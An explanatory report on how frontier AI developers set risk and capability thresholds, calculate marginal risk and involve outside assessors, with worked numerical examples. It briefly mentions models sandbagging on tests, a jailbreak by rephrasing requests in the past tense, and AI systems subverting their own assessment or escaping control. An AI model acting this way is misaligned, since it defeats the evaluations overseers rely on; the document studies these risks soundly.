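# Setting risk thresholds and involving third parties in the risk management of general-purpose AI

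## What managing the risks of general-purpose AI involves

General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, and companies build them into many products. The most capable are called frontier models. Managing their risks means working out what harm a model could do, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and then reducing the risk to that level or withholding the model. The method comes largely from older industries where failures kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, describes risk management for AI as still at an early stage. Companies test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them, but no combination of these safeguards is perfectly reliable.

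### Risk, tolerance and thresholds

Risk managers use "risk" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, to mean a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it this way. Some general business standards also count good outcomes and threats to a company's own goals as risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the definition that safety engineers use, which is the probability and severity of harm to people. "Risk" has that meaning here.

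A town swimming pool can illustrate most of the other terms. The inherent risk is the risk of drowning with no fence, lifeguard or rules. The residual risk is what remains once the town has put those in place. The council's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it is willing to accept, which cannot be zero unless the pool stays shut. A risk threshold expresses that tolerance as a specific limit, such as one death in ten million visits.

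The council cannot observe a death rate before the pool opens, so it might also adopt a rule about depth: any pool deeper than 1.4 metres must have a lifeguard on duty. Similarly, a capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers set safeguards or a halt. It stands in for risk because ability is easier to measure. Pool depth is also easy to measure, but it doesn't show who will swim there or whether the lifeguard is paying attention.

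Frontier AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the level of risk. These thresholds capture the possibility of harm but tend to leave out the circumstances that make it likely. A test can show that a model writes working malware without showing how many criminals would use it or what defences they would meet. Ziosi and colleagues note that US aviation, by contrast, uses a risk threshold, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

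Marginal risk is the risk that something adds compared with a baseline. If the town already has an unguarded lake, the council could argue that the pool adds little danger, since people would swim anyway. Developers similarly argue that a model adds little risk beyond that of existing tools or rival models. The result depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several, including human performance, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that each release can look harmless compared with the last while the total risk rises.

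### The standard process

Standards bodies divide risk management into stages, whose names vary a little between standards. Ziosi and colleagues use five, following the general standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They show how the stages connect with an example in which criminals use a model to attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

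In planning, the developer writes down the scope (what the model is for, who will use it, and how people might foreseeably misuse it) and the criteria (how much risk the developer will accept). Setting the limit before testing matters because a company that has already seen the results can always choose a limit that the model passes.

Risk identification means listing what could go wrong and how. Here the source of risk is the model's skill at writing code and convincing emails, the event is a successful attack, and the consequences are lost money and stolen data. The developer also lists the controls it already has, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, and records all of this in a risk register.

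In risk analysis, the developer estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from its own test results and any information outsiders can provide. One approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe breaks the scenario into steps, estimates how attackers perform at each step without AI, and then uses test scores to judge how much the model changes those estimates. For example, suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $100,000, or $2 million. If the model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the yearly loss becomes $6 million, of which the model has added $4 million. Every input is an estimate, and a single total can hide how uncertain the inputs are.

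In evaluation, the developer compares the result with the limit it set at the start. If that limit was an added loss of $1 million a year, a model expected to exceed it fails, and the developer moves to mitigation. Safety engineers rank mitigations by how dependable they are: safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions and warnings, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For a model, the nearest thing to safe design is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, though the parallel is imperfect. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that filtering data can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

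After mitigation, the developer estimates the risk again. If safeguards keep the attempts to 1,100 and the success rate to 2%, the added loss falls to $200,000, which is within the limit. If nothing brings the risk below the limit, NIST advises safely stopping development and deployment until the organisation can manage the risk. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue through all five stages, and the developer may return to any stage in response to new evidence.

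NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides much the same work into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture that the other three depend on. Map establishes the setting in which people will use a system and identifies the risks there. Measure covers testing, analysing and tracking those risks. Manage covers deciding how to respond to them and committing money and staff to the response. The framework is voluntary, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as "use-case agnostic". NIST is now revising it. The framework gives no figure for how much risk is too much. Where no existing rule defines a reasonable risk tolerance, NIST leaves organisations to define one. It concedes that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable where the difficulties of specifying a tolerance remain unresolved.

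### Why general-purpose models strain the process

Risk management works best for a product with a single purpose. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, knows what the pump is for, who will wear it and how earlier pumps failed. According to Ziosi and colleagues, existing AI standards mostly assume such a product because standards bodies largely developed them before general-purpose models arrived.

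A developer cannot list every use of a model that accepts any request in plain language, and it must also consider misuse. It cannot test every use either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers got past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. However, generality does not excuse every failure to anticipate misuse. Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, but they also observe that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios at all, and they class the problem as a shortcoming in implementation.

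Developers find out what a general-purpose model can do after they train it, whereas engineers design a pump to deliver a particular dose. What developers find depends on how thoroughly they test the model. A test may allow the model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will give it, so a low score does not establish the limit of the model's ability. In experiments, some models have also scored below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

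Good scores can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers trained models further to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as the more reliable versions on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models.

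Other companies then build on the model. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), connect it to other software and sell the result to a hospital or a bank. NIST notes that the original developer often has no information about these uses, and that the company deploying the system may not realise that its use carries risks the developer never considered. A fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. There is no standard method for listing a system's dependencies, or for deciding who is responsible for the points where one company's work connects to another's.

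Likelihood is hard to estimate without a record of accidents. Aviation has decades of crash investigations, but many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which Ziosi and colleagues caution may over-represent events that attracted publicity. Many safeguards are also too new to have a track record. Estimates of the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened may have to rest on expert judgement.

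The remaining difficulty has more to do with incentives than with measurement. Many of the harms fall on people who neither built the model nor bought it, such as the victims of fake intimate images. The developer does not suffer these harms, and it may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a release for more testing. The law only partly corrects this, because although victims can sue, harms are hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread across several companies. The developer also holds most of the evidence, including the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the internal test results. It has some legitimate reasons for keeping these private, such as security and intellectual property. A company can therefore accept a risk on behalf of people who cannot check its reasoning. As of February 2026, no established mechanism existed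 for validating such decisions before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and this gap is much of the case for outside assessment.

### The parties

The developer trains the model and decides whether to release it. Downstream developers adapt it, and a deployer, such as a bank that offers its customers a chatbot, puts the finished system into use. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

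*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a rule for dividing the work. An organisation should take on a risk management task if it has enough information and ability to act on it, or substantially more than others in the chain. By that rule, the original developer is mainly responsible for testing for dangerous abilities, because it has the training records and full access to the model, and the bank is mainly responsible for checking how the chatbot treats its customers.

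Evaluators test models, sometimes with fixed sets of questions and sometimes by red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses before others do. Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Either may work inside or outside the company. NIST recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it. A company can do that with its own staff, but they still answer to the same management.

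Government institutes write guidance, and some, such as NIST, also test models. In July 2026, NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes everyone with a part in AI risk management, distinguishes end users, who work with the system directly, from affected individuals and communities, who may never use it. Someone whose loan application was scored by a bank's model belongs to the second group. Both groups bear residual risk, and neither usually has a say in how large it is.

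"Third party" can mean an outside assessor, who is independent of the developer and tests the model or checks the developer's claims, or a supplier of software or data. NIST's definition of "third-party entities" covers both vendors and evaluators, but the passages of the framework that deal with third parties by name (Govern 6 and Manage 3) mostly concern suppliers. Measure 1.3, which covers outside checking, uses the term "independent assessors" instead. So a company with a thorough "third-party risk" programme may have vetted every vendor but let no outsider test its model. From here on, "third party" means an outside assessor, except where the text expressly concerns suppliers.

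## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A developer that follows the standard process must write down its risk limit before testing the model, but NIST's framework doesn't specify a figure. Regulators of aircraft, reactors, ships and medicines have all had to choose limits. Their methods place different requirements on companies, and some apply to AI better than others.

### Ways to set a tolerance

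An absolute limit sets a maximum probability for a given harm that no company may exceed, such as US aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both this limit and those for UK nuclear power, where a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A regulator weighs the benefits of flying or of electricity when it sets the limit. After that, an airline can't exceed the limit by arguing that its route is especially useful, and every competitor must meet the same limit.

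Numerical risk thresholds are less scientific than they look. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues, and the figures now differ widely. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Behrens and Özcan compare AI with four older industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and note that France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. Some regulators also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same death toll. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. An AI developer that borrowed a threshold would have to say which industry it came from and why it chose that industry.

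The principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) applies to risks between two limits. An activity must stop if its risk is above the upper limit, and the operator need do nothing more if the risk is below the lower one. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a filter on a model's answers would cost $3 million a year and prevent $2 million of expected losses. The filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it, because $3 million is not grossly disproportionate to $2 million.

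ALARP is attractive because it requires a company to keep reducing risk even after it gets under the upper limit. Critics call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution. Someone also has to judge whether a company has done enough. UK nuclear operators have to make a written case for each plant, which the regulator then reviews. A developer that applied ALARP to itself would decide whether its own further safety measures were worth the cost.

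Risk-bearing capacity, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the techniques in the existing standards, is the amount of risk an organisation can take on without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. It can help a company decide how much to borrow, but it is a poor guide to public safety because it counts only the company's own losses. A rich developer might survive the lawsuits from a harm that ruined thousands of people, while a start-up close to bankruptcy has little more to lose from a disaster than from an ordinary business failure. Risk-bearing capacity is still worth calculating, because a company that could not pay for the damage it might cause has a reason to buy insurance or take less risk.

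European transport regulation uses another principle, that a new system must be at least as good as what exists (in French, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB). For example, a new signalling system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. Nobody has to put a price on a life or agree on an absolute figure, and safety can only hold steady or improve. But the principle only works if people already accept the existing system as safe and someone knows how safe it is. Neither condition clearly holds for frontier AI, where the existing system may be a model released a few months earlier.

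The remaining method weighs expected harms against expected benefits. Medicines regulators, for example, may accept a drug with serious side effects if it treats a fatal disease. In Denmark, the balance can change after approval as patient data comes in. Maritime regulators tried to weigh the two more systematically by calculating how much benefit society should get in return for the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss much of what AI might offer, such as fundamental scientific advances. They still think a systematic weighing may be necessary, because AI's benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry.

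The comparison with medicines has a further weakness. A patient who risks a medicine's side effects also stands to benefit from it, but the people harmed by a frontier model may not be the ones it helps. For example, a model may help a programmer in one country and also help someone attack a hospital in another with ransomware. An absolute limit on risk protects those harmed better than a requirement that total benefits exceed total harms, which is a reason to keep a limit even where a developer also weighs harms and benefits below it.

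### What the older limits rest on

Nobody could confirm a limit such as 1 in 10,000 per year just by waiting for accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower would require about 30,000 accident-free years of operation, which five AI developers would take 6,000 years to accumulate. Nuclear engineers instead estimate the risk by tracing how an accident could start and spread through a reactor, then combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts that fail often enough to measure.

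Frontier AI has no comparable stock of parts with known failure rates. Koessler and colleagues point to the thin record of accidents and to how poorly anyone understands why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they want. Criminals also adapt to safeguards, whereas mechanical parts don't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, adds two more differences in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*: in mature fields, the worst case falls far short of extinction, and the system under assessment can't subvert the assessment.

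Risk thresholds for AI have no settled unit of time. Risk is measured per flight-hour in aviation and per reactor-year in nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the harm would fall outside that period. Geographic limits are also hard to set. American nuclear limits cover people living within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society, but a cyberattack planned with a chatbot can hit a target anywhere.

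### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues still argue that developers should set risk thresholds. A capability threshold, such as "the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen", describes an ability, which matters only because of the harm it might lead to. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating that harm may guard more heavily against a skill few people would misuse than against one many would. Risk thresholds are stated in deaths or dollars, so the company can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Risk thresholds also leave engineers free to find better safeguards, since they specify the result rather than the method.

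A model's capabilities are easier to measure than its risks, and test results, though flawed, are much less uncertain than any estimate of how many people a model will kill. So Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

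Suppose a developer will accept an added yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 that someone carries out a mass-casualty biological attack with its model's help. Suppose also that ten groups attempt such an attack each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 100,000. Biologists and security specialists would judge how skilled a model must be to help that much, and that level of skill becomes the capability threshold.

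But nobody knows whether ten groups would try, or one, or a hundred. With a hundred groups, the permitted increase falls to 1 in a million, and a much less capable model would exceed it. A sceptic can reasonably say that this estimate is too loose to base anything on, and that giving it as a number makes a guess look like a measurement.

Koessler and colleagues accept most of the premise, calling the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds. But a company that declares a certain level of biological skill too dangerous without estimating the risk is still assuming something about how many people would misuse it, and outsiders can't challenge that assumption if nobody has written it down. Even a rough estimate can also be good enough to catch a large mistake. If a capability threshold allows a hundred times the stated risk under every plausible assumption about the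 number of groups, the company has set the threshold in the wrong place.

Risk estimates are looser for some harms than for others. Estimates for ordinary cybercrime can start from attack statistics and incident reports. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses such data to estimate the risk without AI, and then how much AI adds, in scenarios that include phishing and ransomware against small firms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the same approach, with historical rates and review by specialists, but acknowledges that no such baseline exists for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. A risk threshold can therefore be useful in practice for ransomware, but is closer to a statement of intent for loss of control.

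Dishonest estimates may be a bigger problem than inaccurate ones. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to estimate its risk as low, and a risk threshold strengthens that incentive. The estimates are so uncertain that the company can usually find assumptions that produce a low one. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario into steps and giving each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much the model helps with acquiring the agent and another how much it helps with releasing it. Regulators could also check the company's figures or produce their own.

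The sceptic's objection is therefore strongest against a strict rule that bars a company from releasing a model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. For now, Koessler and colleagues prefer a milder response to an estimate above the limit, such as notifying the board or the regulator, or running more tests, possibly with outside evaluators.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The risk to the public grows with the number of developers, even if each keeps to its own limit. Suppose five developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that their models cause a mass-casualty event. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 5 in 10,000 a year, and about 1 in 200 over a decade. To hold the total at 1 in 10,000 a year, each developer would have to accept no more than 1 in 50,000, and less if a sixth joined.

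American space regulators have faced a small version of this problem. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is roughly the sum of the old limits. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" for AI that sets a limit for each component of a system's risk. A budget shared among companies would work the same way, but someone would have to decide how much risk to allot to each company.

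Risk can also build up over successive releases, even if each adds only a little. Suppose a company lets each new model add up to 10% to its predecessor's risk. If every release adds the full 10%, the risk grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, after ten releases and about 6.7 after twenty. If the limit were instead 10% above the original model's risk, the second release would exceed it, at 21%.

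Much of the criticism of marginal risk rests on calculations like these. In the first example, each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 1 in 10,000. In the second, each release looks almost harmless because the baseline has risen too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk, as happens when each release adds a fixed percentage.

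Competitors' models are particularly hard to use as a baseline for risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. The usual reasoning is that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company does little to reduce overall risk by keeping its own safeguards strong. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could know how a rival's model compares, because rivals keep many details of their models' abilities and safeguards private, and companies struggle to assess even their own models.

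For deliberate misuse, the reasoning also requires that criminals know about the less guarded model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, it mostly fails, because the harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly guarded model. Williams and colleagues add that if every company follows this policy, the least careful one sets the standard for all. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax a safety rule because a competitor has killed more passengers.

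They also offer a legal comparison in which a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, yet some courts would hold all five operators liable.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that, since there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is not negligible if the total is unacceptable. A commenter disputes the division with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Together they make disaster 99.2% likely. If one of them quits, the figure is still 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is only about 3 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but the example is a poor defence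 of marginal risk, because all three developers could report a small number when disaster was almost certain.

Marginal risk does have a sound use, because a developer's decision affects only the risk its model adds. If anyone can already find dangerous information in a library, a chatbot that refuses to repeat it protects very few people. Counting attacks that would have happened without the model would not help the developer decide whether to release it. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for dangers that AI creates, such as loss of control.

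It is also easier to measure. Researchers can give one group a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a task. They don't need to know how often anyone attempts a real attack. Even Williams and colleagues call the general approach sensible and object mainly to using competitors as the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, uses the idea to decide which dangers deserve attention. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) finds safety frameworks most valuable where a model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

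The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that releasing such a model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and widely available. It also warns against treating an assessment made at release as final. Other people can later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections, so the added risk may grow.

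Much of the dispute is about which baseline a company uses and whether it says so. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, a world without modern AI (for instance, one with only 2023-level technology), with a moving baseline, a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which they mean. The fixed baseline measures how much AI as a whole has raised the risk, and the moving one measures how much a particular release changes it. A company that reported risk only against the moving baseline could pass every check in the ten-release example.

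Reporting both absolute and marginal risk would be better, and at least one developer seems to be heading that way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's revised policy, thezvi writes that Anthropic aims to be candid about absolute risk in its periodic risk reports, even where a model adds little marginal risk. The increase in risk should also be reported in absolute terms because, as Koessler and colleagues observe, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

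### Who has the authority to decide

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, a government agency defines the acceptable level of risk and the company has to prove that its product complies. Frontier AI developers have mostly done both themselves.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set the limits because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives, since a company's models mostly endanger people outside it. Another reason, from the five-developer example, is that no single company can cap the total risk or tell its rivals to accept a fifth of it each.

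Companies understand their models better than any government does, and a regulator would need considerable expertise to check their risk estimates. That is the case for letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is mainly an argument about who should estimate the risk. Although the likelihood of a disaster may be a technical question, the acceptable likelihood depends on values, and engineers have no special authority over those. This also partly answers the worry that ordinary people know too little to take part in the decision. American nuclear regulators, for example, consulted the public when they set their safety goals.

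The best evidence on what specialists think comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Of the 379 experts invited from government, business, academia and civil society, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation with open questions drew 45 participants. The experts' average ratings on who should set thresholds were as follows.

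| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts rated the statement that companies alone should decide how much risk is acceptable lowest in the survey. They were nearly as firm about the reason, rating the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process at 1.54. They rated only one statement higher, at 1.56, which was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. But they did not simply want the state to decide instead, as Koessler and colleagues' argument might suggest. They also wanted a smaller role for the general public, rating its input at 0.66, compared with 1.04 for the people most affected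 and 1.43 for academic and research institutions.

They favoured an approach close to Britain's nuclear regulation, with an upper limit for unacceptable risk (1.25), a lower one for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), and ALARP in between (0.90). They rated expert opinion, other industries' limits and cost-benefit analysis almost equally, at about 0.6, as ways to set these limits. They wanted risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22) but were evenly split on whether thresholds should strictly determine them (0.00), mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable.

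Koessler and colleagues' central proposal, to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, received only moderate support overall (0.54). Respondents from the private sector, who are the most likely to have to apply it, were neutral (−0.08), while others were in favour (0.70).

The survey is a limited guide to what anyone should do. Nearly half the experts lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Schuett and colleagues never asked whether risk thresholds were a good idea, and they admit that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds were. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the paper that argues for risk thresholds, so the two works are not fully independent. The kind of panel the experts preferred would still need someone to appoint its members and enforce its decisions, and for harms that cross borders, it is unclear which government would do this.

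Where no regulator has set a limit on risk, Koessler and colleagues say companies should set their own. Outsiders can hold a company to its limit only if they can tell when the company has crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on whether they define their risk tolerance in terms that external parties can verify, and all scored below 25%.

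## Turning a risk tolerance into measurable thresholds

A developer can measure how well a model does on tests and how often its safeguards fail when someone tries to get past them, but it can't directly measure how much harm the model will cause. So it has to convert its limit on harm into limits on what it can measure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how to do this.

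### Pairing a risk indicator with a control indicator

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, ask developers to set thresholds in pairs. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, usually a test score. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, such as how often attempts to trick the model fail. Each pair forms an if-then rule. If the model reaches a given score, the safeguards must reach a given target. Their example, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must protect it against theft to a specified security level, to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

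Setting any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third. In principle, a developer could allow a more capable model by building stronger safeguards, but Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the worst harms. Developers therefore mostly have to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities. If the safeguards fall short of the target, development stops until they meet it.

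A risk model estimates how likely each step of a harm scenario is, which lets developers translate a test score into an amount of harm. They can do most of this work before the final training run, because they can roughly predict an AI model's scores from the computing power they plan to use. Starting early helps because strong security takes a long time to build and because the team is under less pressure from a release date.

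Companies that skip the risk model still end up with a risk tolerance. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a forum post about the SaferAI framework, illustrates this with a conversation its authors say they have often had. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak because a particular threat could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and, when asked, says this is acceptable. The post points out that no test of the model could settle their disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept.

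### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer worries that extremist groups will use its model to carry out chemical attacks, and it will accept at most 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one a century. Its specialists expect twenty attempts a year with or without the model. They divide an attack into three steps and estimate the chance of success at each, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. They disagree about how much the model would help with the second step, so the table gives a lower and a higher estimate.

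| | Without the model | With the model (lower) | With the model (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a workable plan | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Producing the weapon | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Releasing it undetected | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Whole attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Attacks added by the model | – | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Share of added risk that safeguards must stop | – | 87.5% | 94.4% |

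The chance that a whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each of the three steps, and multiplying it by twenty attempts gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. On the lower estimate, the model adds 0.08 successful attacks a year. The tolerance of 0.01 is one-eighth of that, so the safeguards must stop the other 87.5%. In general, the required share is 1 − T / [N × (p₁ − p₀)], where T is the tolerance, N is the number of attempts, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with the model.

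The developer can now pair a risk indicator with a control indicator. The risk indicator might be how often novices in a trial produce a workable plan using the model, with a threshold of half the time. The control indicator would be the share of determined attackers whom the safeguards stop, with a target of 87.5%.

That target is sensitive to its inputs. If the specialists raise one estimate at one step from 10% to 20%, the share of the added risk allowed to get past the safeguards falls from 12.5% to 5.6%. Doubling the number of attempts to forty, with success at 0.5%, has nearly the same effect, lowering that share to 6.25%. A careful developer would publish the range of targets and design safeguards to meet the stricter end.

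A filter that blocks 87.5% of harmful requests stops a smaller share of attackers, because they can try again. If each try had an independent 12.5% chance of getting through, about 74% of attackers would succeed within ten tries. To limit that share to 12.5%, the filter would have to block about 98.7% of tries.

A developer can also start from its safeguards and work out the capability threshold. If the best available safeguards stop only 80% of the added risk, the model may add no more than 0.05 attacks a year before safeguards. The developer then has to set the threshold where an attack's chance of success reaches 0.35%, not 0.5%. The limit is tighter still when other dangers are counted, because Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among its risks. If half of the 0.01 went to cyberattacks, the safeguards against chemical attacks would have to stop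 about 94% of the added risk even on the lower estimate.

### Where the estimates come from

For AI misuse, many of the probabilities must come from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and answer again. The organisers rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty. For each step of an attack, they ask how likely a criminal group would be to succeed if a given task were the hardest that its AI model could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges and combines them to give a spread of possible totals.

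The organisers also need to know whether experts are checking the numbers they are given. In one test, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Those specialists covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which still required about fifty estimates from each person in each round.

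The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminals or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also differed widely in how confident they were in their own ranges. Their estimates of AI's effect spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a problem for setting thresholds because the hardest tasks represent the most capable models, for which thresholds matter most.

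Panels like this are too slow to supply the thousands of estimates that nine scenarios need, so the team also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different imaginary experts. Its probabilities were close to the human ones, but it often gave much lower quantities and therefore a lower total risk. It was also more certain than the humans, especially about highly capable AI. A developer that replaced its panel with a language model might set looser thresholds and be more confident in them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies this kind of substitution, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Human panels are also biased. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, much-publicised failure.

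In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, which it published so that other experts could say which ones they thought were wrong. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* gives the precedent of nuclear power, where the first risk estimates were poor, but making them exposed the methods to outside criticism, and both the estimates and the reactors improved.

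In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used a similar calculation to set a target for safeguards. They estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a developer would have to limit criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

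The 1.5% target is much less certain than it looks. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm is proportional to the estimate. Across that interval alone, the target ranges from about 7% to 0.7%. Most of the other inputs are placeholders that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves, and they assume that AI gives defenders no help. They took the $1 billion figure from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, whereas their total consists mostly of many small frauds and infections.

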